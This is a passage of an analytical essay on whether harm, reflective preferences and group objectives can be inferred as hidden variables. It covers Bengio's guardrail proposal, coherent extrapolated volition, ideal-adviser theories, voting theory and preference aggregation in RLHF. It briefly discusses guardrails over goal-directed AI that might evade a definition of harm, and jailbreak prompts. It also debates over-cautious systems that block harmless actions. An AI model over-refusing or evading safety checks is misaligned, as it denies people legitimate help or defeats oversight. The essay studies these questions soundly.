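Whether the guarantee covers "this action is harmful" therefore depends on which of these statements the phrase stands for. Designers can bring it within the guarantee by replacing "harmful" with a definite event, like the one in the first row. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) take this approach. They seek to bound the probability that an agent violates a given safety specification, and treat harm as an event that either happens or doesn't, without defining it.

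The 2026 paper leaves the choice of event to people but gives examples. In one, a single actor gains more than a specified amount of resources or influence. In another, a chatbot does severe psychological harm to a given number of initially healthy users. The amount and the number are definite, but someone must still judge what counts as "severe".

According to the same paper, finding a definition of harm that could withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Bengio and colleagues argue that their definition doesn't have to be that robust, because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. Their argument is reasonable when the guardrail screens the predictor's own answers, since training never rewards the predictor for evading the definition. It is less reassuring when the guardrail screens another AI system that does have goals,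 because that system might find harmful actions that the definition misses.

Designers could instead use the third row and define harm as whatever most people would call harmful. But in the vault example, a variable for what people would say was the wrong one to learn, because people could be wrong about the diamond. If there are also facts about harm beyond people's opinions, the guarantee doesn't cover them. If there are none, the system can learn only opinions, and someone has to decide whose opinions count and how well informed those people must be. Either way, the representation claim is weaker for values than for wishes like Yoshua's preference for red.

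### A posterior over definitions of harm

Perhaps nobody has to choose a single definition of harm. In a February 2024 post, Bengio proposed that a system consider every plausible interpretation of harm. He suggested that a description of the relevant harms could come from a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The system would then reject an action if any plausible hypothesis predicts that it will do major harm. If the correct hypothesis is among the plausible ones, the system will reject every action that would really do such harm.

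Under this rule, a false hypothesis that the system considers plausible only makes it too cautious. The serious danger is missing a correct one. Bengio expects the system to be less likely to miss theories that people have already written down, because citing an existing theory takes fewer bits than spelling out a new one. The same should apply to definitions of harm.

In the comments on a forum that republished the proposal, one alignment researcher thought that almost all the interesting work lay in finding out whether a hypothesis implies harm, which is ELK in a very general form. Another suggested that the proposal might avoid the need to solve ELK. The system could learn a range of definitions of harm broad enough to include the right one along with wrong ones, such as "a person's best guess would be that this outcome is bad", and reject any plan that was harmful under any of them.

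A third commenter replied that this idea was not new, since researchers working on assistance games and related methods had already kept posteriors over reward functions and acted conservatively on them. In inverse reward design, for example, the machine treats the reward function its designer wrote as evidence about the one the designer wanted. Other methods infer people's preferences from the state in which they have left their surroundings. The resemblance supports the design claim, since a posterior over definitions of harm and a posterior over reward functions are both probability distributions over what counts as good or bad.

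The same commenter's more serious objection was that a system that considered every possible definition of harm would be safe but completely useless. For example, suppose each definition wrongly includes 10% of harmless actions, independently of the others. With 20 definitions, a harmless action falls outside all of them with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 100, the probability is about one in 38,000.

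Real definitions overlap, so the figures would be less extreme. But one simple definition is that harm occurs whenever people wouldn't understand what is going on. Another commenter thought a hypothesis like this would keep enough probability to paralyse the system. Choosing a set of definitions that covers all the real harms and still lets the system act may be about as hard as finding one good definition.

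Some commenters blamed the strict rule. A system could instead average over the definitions and refer an action to people if the overall probability of harm was too high. With a posterior, people could also choose how unlikely a definition must be before the system ignores it, and vary that threshold with the context. Sceptics doubted that this would work much better than an ensemble, in which the system compares the answers of a handful of separately trained models.

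In another reply, a commenter argued that some paralysis is acceptable. An AI system that often freezes shouldn't be in charge of a burning aeroplane, but it could still help to invent new technology. The commenter also worried that programmers would keep reducing the system's caution until it did something useful.

Doing nothing can also cause harm. A system that considers only the harm its actions might do would never pull the lever in a trolley problem, even though more people die if it doesn't. The guardrail in the 2026 paper compares releasing an answer with withholding it, but Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is safer and say that other cases need a separate analysis.

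Averaging over definitions of harm also requires explaining what their probabilities mean. A probability of 0.3 makes sense if it is the probability that the people who wrote the safety specification had that definition in mind. What they had in mind is a fact about them, and their drafts and other remarks are evidence about it, so it can be an ordinary hidden variable. It is much less clear what it would mean for a definition to have a 0.3 probability of being what harm really is.

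The people who wrote the specification may also not have had anything so definite in mind. Suppose they never considered a painkiller that would spare a dying patient a week of pain but shorten her life by that week. Even a complete record of their thoughts might then leave the probability split between plausible definitions. A guardrail that blocks any action that is unacceptable under at least one plausible definition would then block the painkiller, no matter how much more the system read.

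## What a person would want on reflection

The people who wrote a safety specification may never have thought about the dying patient's painkiller. If someone described the case to them, explained the medicine and let them talk it over, they might agree to allow the drug. Many writers hold that a machine should serve these idealized preferences, which are what people would want if they knew more and had thought harder.

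The philosopher Peter Railton gave a well-known version of this idea in 1986. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has full and vivid knowledge of Lonnie's body and situation and makes no errors of reasoning. On Railton's account, Lonnie's good is what Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want, which here is clear fluids. Philosophers call a figure like Lonnie-Plus an ideal adviser.

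*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) recommends theories of this kind as a basis for the goals of a very powerful machine. People often wish they had different desires. A woman may want cake, for example, and wish she didn't. A machine that served her present desires would have to work with that conflict, but reflection might resolve it.

The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is coherent extrapolated volition. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, introduces it with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. The diamond is in box B, so in a sense Fred wants box B. A harder question is what Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, would want the code of an AI system to look like. Answering it means working out what he would think after years of education. Yudkowsky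 proposes doing this for all of humanity, to find out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". A later summary, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, adds that they would know themselves perfectly and have better self-control. Combining many people's wishes raises further problems, but the difficulties discussed here already arise with one person.

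Paul Christiano's *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012) tries to make such a definition exact. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for specifying a goal by describing a process that would work it out. Christiano's process starts with a computer emulation of a human brain in a hypothetical world with unlimited computing power. The emulated person could make a pleasant place to work, create colleagues and think for as long as necessary. The AI's goal is whatever this process would eventually produce. The AI has to reason about the outcome but never has to run the process. Christiano describes this as the first precise goal he knew of that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible results, though he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

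### A wish that has not caused anything

Rain can be a hidden variable in a model of a lawn because it explains why the grass is wet. Fred's present wish for a diamond can be one too, because it explains his choice of a box. But what Fred would say about AI after ten years of study doesn't explain anything he has done, because he has never studied it. A modeller could delete that opinion from a model of Fred and still predict his behaviour just as well.

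Fred's present behaviour can still be evidence about his reflective opinion, since his character influences both. If he shares his food with strangers, he is more likely to favour an AI system that helps strangers. But the opinion doesn't cause the sharing, so it isn't a hidden variable in the usual sense.

Box B seems different only because it is so close to what Fred already wants. We can work out the answer from his wish for the diamond and the diamond's location. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person's present self. Fred would agree with a short-distance wish as soon as he heard the explanation, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

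Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that people's brains may already contain their reflective values. Research suggests that the brain has several systems for assigning value. One repeats whatever worked last time, even in a situation that barely resembles the last one. Another deliberates, using a model of the world. People's choices may be inconsistent because these systems compete, and people who understood their own brains might endorse only the deliberative one. Their reflective values would then be ordinary hidden variables, which neuroscientists might learn to measure.

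Treating the habitual system's influence as a mistake is a normative assumption, though a convenient one for the first view of human objectives, that they are variables like any other. People might not endorse the deliberative system alone, and that system can also be wrong about the world. Lonnie may have deliberated carefully before asking for milk.

### Computing a counterfactual from a theory

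A defender of the reduction can reply that a world model can be used to work out what would happen in cases that never arise, as well as to find the causes of what has already happened. An engineer can estimate whether a bridge would hold a lorry that will never cross it. The answer didn't cause any of her measurements, but it follows from a theory of the bridge. If she has several theories and a probability for each, she also has a probability that the bridge would hold.

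The same method works for people. Let w be a theory of the world, including the person, and let c be an idealization procedure, such as an hour's discussion with a doctor. Let f_c(w) be what she would want after going through c if w is true. Given data D, the probability that she would want v is

P(f_c = v | D) = Σ_w P(w | D) × [f_c(w) = v]

where the bracket equals 1 if the theory gives that answer and 0 if it doesn't. If a theory leaves the outcome partly to chance, the probability of v under that theory replaces the bracket. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* has a utility function of this form, which scores a possible world by how good its author would judge it after idealized reflection.

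Suppose a machine has three theories about a woman who helped write the safety specification, and it then learns that she gives money to a hospice.

| What matters most to her | Prior | Chance that she gives to a hospice | Posterior after learning that she does | Her view of the painkiller after an hour's discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relieving pain | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.625 | Allow it |
| Length of life | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.125 | Forbid it |
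| The patient's own choice | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.250 | Allow it |

The probability that she would allow the painkiller rises from 0.70 to 0.875. She has never thought about the painkiller, yet her donation is evidence about what she would think of it.

This approach also avoids part of Mindermann and Armstrong's problem, because a modeller can define f_c(w) by what a person would say or choose after reflecting. The woman at breakfast would ask for tea whether she loved it or had a reversed planner. But the modeller still makes a normative assumption in choosing c and in treating what she asks for at the end as what she really wants.

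A quantity can also be well defined but impossible to work out in practice. A commenter on Christiano's post *Formalizing value extrapolation* gives an example. Christiano's definition starts from data about a person's brain. Suppose the designers replace the data with a cryptographic hash, a code from which nobody can feasibly recover the original, and add an instruction to search for the data that match it. The new definition specifies the same values, and people can still be fairly sure that torture is bad according to those values, but a machine that had only the definition couldn't work this out.

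Christiano hoped that a machine could learn about the result by watching or asking people, since they can already reason about what such a process would conclude. The commenter doubted that the machine could frame the questions without a usable model of a human. That worry is less serious for a system trained on human writing, which can ask in plain language. But the machine's uncertainty is now partly about the result of a calculation, and thinking for longer may reduce it more than collecting facts about the world.

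### The same arguments in two orders

The formula works only after someone has chosen c. A person might reach one view of the painkiller after an hour's discussion with a doctor and a different view after a month of looking after dying patients.

Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to leave her money to her family or to strangers who need it more. A machine has a complete and correct theory of her and the world, so a single w has probability 1. The machine records her leaning as a score, which is positive if she favours her family and negative if she favours the strangers. She is undecided, so her score is 0. She plans to read an essay on loyalty, which would normally move her 3 points towards her family, and an essay on need, which would normally move her 3 points the other way. But an essay that goes against her current leaning has only a third of its usual effect.

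| Procedure | Her score | What she would want |
|---|---|---|
| Read the loyalty essay, then the one on need | 3 − 1 = 2 | Leave the money to her family |
| Read the essay on need, then the one on loyalty | −3 + 1 = −2 | Leave the money to strangers |
| Read both essays twice, starting with loyalty | 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4 | Leave the money to her family |
| Read both essays twice, starting with need | −3 + 1 − 3 + 1 = −4 | Leave the money to strangers |
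| Judge each essay as if she had not read the other | 3 − 3 = 0 | Still undecided |

Each procedure has a definite result, and the machine can predict each one with certainty. It has nothing more to learn about Ruth, but it still can't determine what she would want on reflection until someone specifies which procedure counts. It could give each row a probability of 0.2 and average the results, but those weights wouldn't describe any uncertainty about the world.

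Someone might answer that idealization should remove accidents such as reading order. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior whatever order the evidence comes in, and the last row of the table likewise doesn't depend on the order of the essays. This approach would give a definite answer if the essays had unequal weight. For example, if the essay on need were worth 4 points, the last row would favour the strangers by 1 point, although Ruth would still choose her family if she read about loyalty first.

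This answer assumes that what Ruth takes from the first essay shouldn't affect how she reads the second. That is right if the second essay has less effect because she is tired. But some things people learn ought to change how they read. Someone who has just read about misleading statistics, for example, should be more suspicious of the next advertisement, and she can check whether her suspicion made her more accurate. If what is good for Ruth just is what she would want on reflection, there is no independent way to tell whether she learned something from the loyalty essay or was biased by it.

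Such effects might disappear over a long enough period of reflection. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* hypothesizes that a person with the right time and resources for reflection would converge on a single utility function. Nobody knows whether this is true. The rows in which Ruth reads everything twice show that longer reflection can also make an early accident more influential.

Christiano's procedure might behave like this too. One commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation* pointed out that the emulated person has to build a world from scratch, so early decisions could affect all the later ones and even change the person's character. Christiano also mentioned that the person would soon realize the situation was hypothetical, which might change their views about whether people in hypothetical situations matter.

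Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread". Where people's extrapolated wishes diverge, he wants the system to leave options open, and a young system that finds too much chaos should ask a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. This rule is sensible, and a good world model would help by showing where procedures give different results. But it doesn't settle Ruth's case, because her executor will have to pay the money to somebody.

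### Whether to trust the adviser

Even with a settled procedure, philosophers have also asked why anyone should follow an ideal adviser. In 1994, David Sobel argued that such an adviser may be impossible to construct. To compare the lives open to a person, the adviser has to know what each is like from the inside. One might be the life of an Amish farmer who has never known any alternative. An adviser who remembers dozens of other lives can't experience that life as the farmer does. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, all the memories have to return at once for the final comparison, and it is unclear why the adviser's reaction to them should be decisive. Sobel also suggested that an adviser might see the ordinary person's life as most people see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

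Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that how a person reacts to information depends on her character, and that she may be unable to appreciate some lives without becoming a different sort of person. A timid woman might have to become bold to understand what is good about a soldier's life. Rosati asks why the timid woman should then accept the bold woman's verdict about what is good for her.

A defender could say that the adviser doesn't have to be the same person, since patients sensibly take advice from doctors. But patients trust doctors because doctors know about health, and what is healthy doesn't depend on what the doctor wants. On an ideal-adviser theory, by contrast, the adviser's wants make something good for the person.

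Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, turns this difference into a general challenge. People check a watch's battery because the time is independent of the watch, and a watch with a flat battery won't track it. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right and there would be no such reason to check the battery. Similarly, someone who thinks that facts about value are independent of people's wishes can recommend reflection as a way to track those facts, but someone who thinks that people's wishes make things valuable needs another reason to improve the wishes first.

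Sobel, who has defended theories that base a person's good on her desires, offered a reason to consider what she would want if she were informed. He argued that someone who wants a thing because of a false picture of it doesn't really want the thing as it is. Lonnie wants something to settle his stomach, and information would make his desire for milk fit what milk would really do. In *Normative Reasons*, Jurjako compares values with colours. Even if being red depends on how things look to people, it can depend on how they look under suitable conditions, so an account of colour can leave out how they look in the dark. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's answer and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

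These answers seem good enough for Lonnie's milk and Fred's box, where the person is wrong about a plain fact. They help much less with Ruth, who may understand both essays perfectly. People largely agree on which light is good for judging colours, but not on which conditions are right for deciding whom to leave money to.

An adviser with full information would also need a much larger mind than any human's to hold all the relevant facts, and might recommend things that the original person couldn't understand. Yudkowsky proposes giving such distant future selves more power to forbid actions than to require them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for no reason that anyone alive can understand. He thinks this might be a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes, but not to make them fill their lives with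 cheesecake. This rule limits the damage from a bad extrapolation but doesn't help anyone detect one.

### Letting people choose how to reflect

Perhaps Ruth's own views about reflection could determine c. They are present facts about her that affect what she does. For instance, she may sleep on important decisions or ask a friend who usually disagrees with her. A world model can therefore treat her views as ordinary hidden variables. If c(w) is the procedure that she favours according to theory w, then f_c(w)(w), what she would want after that procedure, depends on w alone, so the machine would need no further input about which procedure to use.

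Yudkowsky's proposal includes a step like this. The system first determines which of Fred's wishes he wants it to count, and then works out what those wishes imply. Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but he also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. The system would leave out the wish to kill Steve.

Few people would object to this step in Fred's case. But a man who grew up believing that dancing is sinful may love it and wish he didn't. The same step would discard his love of dancing and keep his wish not to love it, and it isn't obvious why what he wishes he wanted should always take priority over what he wants. Ruth may have no view about which essay to read first.

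People can also be wrong about how to reflect. A man might trust a preacher whose methods he would reject if he knew more about them. We could instead use the procedure he would choose after reflecting, but that reflection also needs a procedure, and so on. Let g(c) be the procedure a person would endorse after reflecting with procedure c. Starting from c₀, the next procedures are c₁ = g(c₀), c₂ = g(c₁), and so on. The sequence settles if it reaches a procedure c that the person would still endorse after using it, so that g(c) = c.

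The regress may well end in this way, but that would not show that Ruth had used the right procedure. After reading the loyalty essay first, she is convinced that she should provide for her family, and she may well conclude that it was the right essay to start with. Had she started with the essay on need, she could have said the same about that one. Either procedure could then lead her to endorse it. A cult's training programme might do the same to its members, if it teaches them that only people who have completed it can see clearly.

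Yudkowsky accepts that programmers have to choose a starting point. Different reasonable starting points might lead to the same final procedure, or to several, each of which would be chosen by its own standards. A system could survey the possibilities to see whether one stands out, and if several good ones remain, he is content with any that gives people a good place to live. That may be reasonable, but he is conceding that the programmers' choice could decide the result.

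Some people don't want to reflect. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical AI with questions from Stuart* worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on competition for status, and that many may want to freeze their views against further change. If c comes from these people's own wishes, reflection stops immediately, and if a designer makes them reflect anyway, the standard is the designer's. The proposal in *New metaethical AI summary and Q and A at UC Berkeley* has a similar gap. It relies on what a brain's own decision algorithm would arrive at if it decided better and avoided "unrelated distortions of value", and a commenter asks how anyone could tell which distortions are unrelated.

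A more modest approach is to take one step at a time. Ruth might trust herself more after a good night's sleep, and then decide in that better state whom to talk to next. Nobody has to define the end of the process in advance. The early steps are often easy to agree on, but they can lead in different directions. A machine could tell Ruth that she would favour her family after one order of reading and strangers after the other. She might find this useful and then make up her mind, but her decision would partly create the preference, so the machine could not have discovered it beforehand as her one true reflective wish.

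The representation claim therefore holds in a modified form. For each exactly specified procedure of reflection, a modeller can write down what a person would want after it, but as a quantity computed from a theory rather than a hidden cause of her behaviour. The inference claim holds for each of these quantities to the extent that the machine can learn the theory and do the calculation. It doesn't extend to the choice of procedure, though sometimes that choice makes no difference. For example, any procedure in which Lonnie learned he was dehydrated would probably lead him to want clear fluids.

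The design claim has a separate problem. If θ stands for what Ruth would want after years of reflection, she can't teach it to the robot in an assistance game, because she doesn't know it herself. The game would have to treat both players as uncertain about θ, much as Chan and colleagues did for a person who is still learning what she likes. The Scientist AI's design doesn't assume that Ruth knows θ, so it would not have to change.

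## Whether a group has an objective to be inferred

Ruth's executor carries out only one person's wishes, but many machines will have to serve a family, a company or a country, whose members want different things. Saying what such a group wants requires an aggregation rule, which turns many people's preferences into one ranking or objective. If the group has a true objective, the rule estimates it, and a machine can treat the objective like any other hidden variable. But if the rule creates the objective, a machine could know every member's preferences and still have no group objective to serve until someone picked a rule.

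### Votes as evidence about a right answer

The case for inference goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet treated votes as evidence. If one of two options really is better, and each voter judges independently and is right more often than wrong, then the option with more votes is more likely to be the better one. *Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) gives an example in which 100 people, each right 60% of the time, vote 55 to 45. That result is about 58 times as likely if the majority is right as if it is wrong, so someone who started with even odds should be 98% sure that the majority is right. The arithmetic is the same as in the wet grass example, with votes as the observations.

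Treating votes as evidence about the right answer suits people who share an aim and disagree about how to achieve it, such as jurors or central bankers. It also shows how much more weight to give better judges. If two of five bankers have been right 90% of the time and the other three 60%, the best rule gives each banker a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the fraction of the time that banker has been right. Each of the better two then has about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others, so when they agree, they outvote the other three.

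With three options, majority votes can form a cycle. Young imagines 60 voters judging which of three policies would cut crime most for the money. Hiring police beats longer sentences by 33 to 27, longer sentences beat training for ex-convicts by 42 to 18, and training beats police by 35 to 25. On Condorcet's approach, a cycle is a sign that some voters have made mistakes, and the most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most pairwise votes. In this example, that ranking is sentences, training, police, which agrees with 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 of the 180 votes. The runner-up, police, sentences, training, agrees with 100. If each judgement is right with probability 0.6, the first ranking is about five times (1.5⁴) as likely as the second.

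*Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (Young, 1988) calls this a statistically correct way to find the most likely ranking. Jean-Charles de Borda's rule, which gives an option one point each time a voter ranks it above another option, is sometimes more accurate for finding the single best option. *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2012) explains that the estimate depends on the assumed pattern of voters' errors, which is the group's version of a planner.

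### When votes express interests

Suppose that 60 people would each gain 1 from option A and nothing from option B, while 40 others would each gain 3 from B and nothing from A. Everyone votes for the option that benefits them, so A wins by 60 to 40. A machine that starts with even odds and treats each vote as a signal with a 0.6 chance of being right will put the odds in favour of A at 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1, even though the total gain would be 120 from B and only 60 from A.

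The machine can draw either conclusion from the same votes, depending on what it assumes about them. A larger sample would not resolve this, because nobody in the group has made a mistake and there is no error to average out. With 600 votes against 400, the odds for A would rise to about 10³⁵ to 1, but total gains would still favour B by two to one.

A good world model could infer that these votes express interests, perhaps because they correlate with people's incomes or addresses. It could also learn each person's gain. This would show that Condorcet's model doesn't fit, but not that adding up gains is the right replacement. The 60 might reply that a decision should benefit as many people as possible.

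Young calls the two ways of thinking about votes "rationalist" and "relativist". On the rationalist view, differences of opinion come from errors about the merits of the options. On the relativist view, they come from different values, so voting is a search for a fair compromise. He shows that his rule for the crime policies suits both views, since the ranking that agrees with the most votes is also the median of the voters' rankings. The choice of view still affects what could overturn the result. A trial showing that training cuts crime most would be a reason to overrule voters who only wanted less crime. A trial of options A and B would give no such reason, because it would only confirm what everyone already knew about their own gains.

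### What Arrow's and Harsanyi's theorems leave open

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked which rules could turn any set of individual rankings into a group ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) starts with three people who rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If these are tastes, none of the three people is wrong, and there is no error to correct. Arrow proved that, except in the simplest cases, no rule meets all of these conditions:

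- it works for any coherent individual rankings;
- it always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a circle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
- no single person's preferences always prevail;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow described his conditions as "value judgments". Any actual rule has to break at least one of them, and data about the members can't show which one to give up.

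Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings, so it doesn't prove that groups have no objectives. Arrow left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The theorem wouldn't apply to a machine that could compare strengths, and Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, agrees that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI. But he points out that philosophers have proved similar results about how good different populations would be, and the difficulty there isn't a lack of information about anyone's preferences. Training on human feedback doesn't avoid these results, because the supervisors' own comparisons contain the same conflicts.

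Eckersley proposes giving the machine an uncertain objective. The objective could leave some comparisons open, but he proves that leaving just one open is never enough. In the voting circle, for example, a machine that accepts that A beats B and B beats C must also accept that A beats C. Alternatively, the machine could be 70% sure that A is better. For a group, as with definitions of harm, it is hard to say what would have a 70% chance of being true.

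The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate it with an example about fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each person's utility scale runs from 0 for a coconut to 1 for a banana. If Ann is indifferent between an apple and an 80% chance of a banana (with a coconut otherwise), an apple is worth 0.8 to her. Suppose a strawberry is worth 0.5 to Bob. A moral scale runs from 0, when both get coconuts, to 1, when both get bananas. We then need to place the outcome where Ann gets an apple and Bob gets a strawberry on the moral scale.

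Compare two lotteries. In the first, a coin decides whether both get these fruits or both get coconuts. In the second, it decides which of them gets their fruit while the other gets a coconut. Ann has the same chances in both lotteries, and so does Bob. Harsanyi assumes that if two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. He also assumes that moral judgements about lotteries follow the usual rules of expected utility. It then follows that

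moral value = w × (Ann's utility) + v × (Bob's utility)

Here w is the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut, and v is the moral value of the reverse. If w and v are both 0.5, the apple and strawberry are worth 0.65. If w is 0.8 and v is 0.2, they are worth 0.74. The theorem allows either pair of weights. Ann's choices among fruits can reveal the 0.8 that multiplies w, and Bob's can reveal the 0.5 that multiplies v, but neither person's choices can reveal w itself.

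In the example with options A and B, let each of the 40 have k times the weight of each of the 60. B is then better if 120k is greater than 60, which means k must be greater than one half. Equal weights are one natural suggestion, and Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive them from a principle of impartiality, on which it doesn't matter who has which level of well-being. That principle is attractive, but it is a moral premise, and it also requires a way to compare different people's well-being, which is a problem for the next section. Even with impartiality and a way to make those comparisons, a rule could give extra weight to those who are worse off. If two people could have 5 units of well-being each, or one could have 10 and the other none, the totals are equal, but the sum of square roots is higher for the even split (about 4.5, compared with 3.2).

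The representation claim therefore holds for each rule. A modeller can write down what the group's objective would be under majority rule, or under a sum with given weights, just as they could write down what Ruth would want after each way of reading the essays. The inference claim applies to the members' preferences, which are the inputs to the rule, but not to the choice of rule.

Sometimes the group has already chosen a rule for making decisions. If a tennis club's constitution says that members decide by majority vote, the club's decision is an ordinary fact, which a machine can learn by reading the constitution and counting the votes. Groups like this probably give the reduction its strongest support. That support is much weaker when members dispute the constitution, or when the "group" is everyone who uses a chatbot, since these people have never agreed on a rule.

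### Principals who disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to what will happen. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, drop this assumption. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that always cuts the cake in half gives each 20. With a robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before they see the cake, both prefer the second robot, which in effect settles a bet between them.

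Critch and Russell call the people a machine serves its principals. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy is better for one principal without being worse for another, with each principal judging by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that a robot can't match the bet if it looks at the cake and then maximizes a fixed weighted sum of the two utilities. If between one third and two thirds of the weight is on Alice, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, and if more than two thirds is on her, it always gives her the whole cake.

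A Pareto-optimal machine instead multiplies each principal's starting weight by the probability their beliefs gave to everything the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, halving it scores 20, and giving it all to Bob scores 3. Over time, the weight shifts towards the principals whose beliefs predict better. When principals share the same beliefs, the weights never change, and the result is Harsanyi's fixed weighted sum.

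This is awkward for the simplest form of the reduction, in which a machine has one posterior over the world, including what Alice and Bob want, and maximizes one fixed combination of their utilities. Such a machine could infer their wishes exactly and predict cakes better than either of them, yet Alice and Bob would both still prefer the robot that settles the bet. To satisfy them, the machine has to keep their two world models separate from its own.

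A defender can reply with one of Critch and Russell's own lemmas. The policy that settles the bet is also the best policy for a single problem in which a hidden coin, tossed at the start, decides whether Alice's model and utility function apply or Bob's do. Shifting the weights is then Bayes' rule applied to the coin. So the mathematics does include a hidden variable, but the coin doesn't stand for anything in the world. Its starting odds are the terms on which Alice and Bob agreed to share the robot, and no evidence about cakes or people could show that those odds were wrong.

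It is also debatable whether a machine should aim for this kind of optimality. If the bakery makes nine red cakes for every green one, Bob's real prospects are worth 3, not 27, and it might be kinder to tell him about the bakery than to take his bet. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and still disagree, and they leave ways of helping principals share information to future work. Choosing whether to serve Bob by his own beliefs or by better ones is like choosing whether to bring Lonnie milk or clear fluids.

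### What preference training does with disagreement

AI developers already combine many people's preferences, often without deliberately choosing a rule for doing so. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers usually train the reward model on a pool of comparisons without identifying who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this a case of "hidden context", meaning anything that affects people's comparisons but isn't an input to the reward model. They prove that the standard method then ranks answers by Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that here scores each answer by its average probability of winning a comparison with another.

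In a hypothetical example, a company trains an assistant for students applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to mention the grants less, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts the few who need the money. People who understand how the system combines their answers also have a reason to misreport their preferences.

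Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the reward model estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single one. They tested this on data in which some comparisons were about helpfulness and others about harmlessness, and the method detected this hidden difference. Penalizing answers with widely spread scores also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers produced by "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards).

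A spread of scores can mean that a machine is 60% sure an answer suits everybody, or that it is certain the answer suits 60% of people. More evidence could resolve the uncertainty in the first case, but it wouldn't reduce the spread in the second, because people actually disagree. An assistance-game robot that treated a crowd as one person with a single objective θ would mistake that disagreement for its own uncertainty.

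In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask how well training on pooled comparisons serves people on average. They describe the usual reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" who best explains everyone's answers. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves, so a method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best possible average.

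They assume that a person who values one answer more than another by d, on a scale from 0 to 1, picks the preferred answer with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)). As in inverse planning, a higher β means more consistent choices. We can rescale the gains in the earlier example to fit this scale, so that 60 people gain 1/3 from A and 40 gain 1 from B.

| How consistently people choose | The 60 pick A | The 40 pick B | A's share of all comparisons | What training favours |
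|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 3 | 73% | 95% | 46% | B |
| β = 9 | 95% | Almost 100% | 57% | A |

More consistent answers can lead to a worse result. When β is 3, people with weaker preferences make more mistakes, so the totals reflect how strongly people feel. When β is 9, almost everyone picks their own favourite, and training favours A, which gives half the average benefit of B.

Another group could produce the same data. If all 100 people gained about 0.03 from A, it would again win 57% of comparisons when β is 9, but now A would be better for everyone. As long as each person makes only one comparison, no amount of data can distinguish the two groups. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 in some cases. Asking the same person about the same pair many times could reveal how much they care, provided that their slips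 were independent, so this part of the problem is ordinary missing evidence.

Distortion also depends on the training method. It is at least about β for the standard method, but stays at about β/2 for Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mix of answers that no other mix beats on average in head-to-head comparisons. Developers usually also require the trained model to stay close to the original one, and the standard method's distortion can then grow exponentially with β or have no limit, depending on how they select the pairs for comparison.

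These results evaluate every method by average utility on a common scale, so they assume an answer to the question that Harsanyi's theorem leaves open. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) continues this work by addressing differences in how people choose, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) by addressing distortion for groups. Looking at groups separately is a sensible addition because a good overall average can hide a badly served minority, such as the students who need Pell Grants.

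### Agreement that people reach by deliberating

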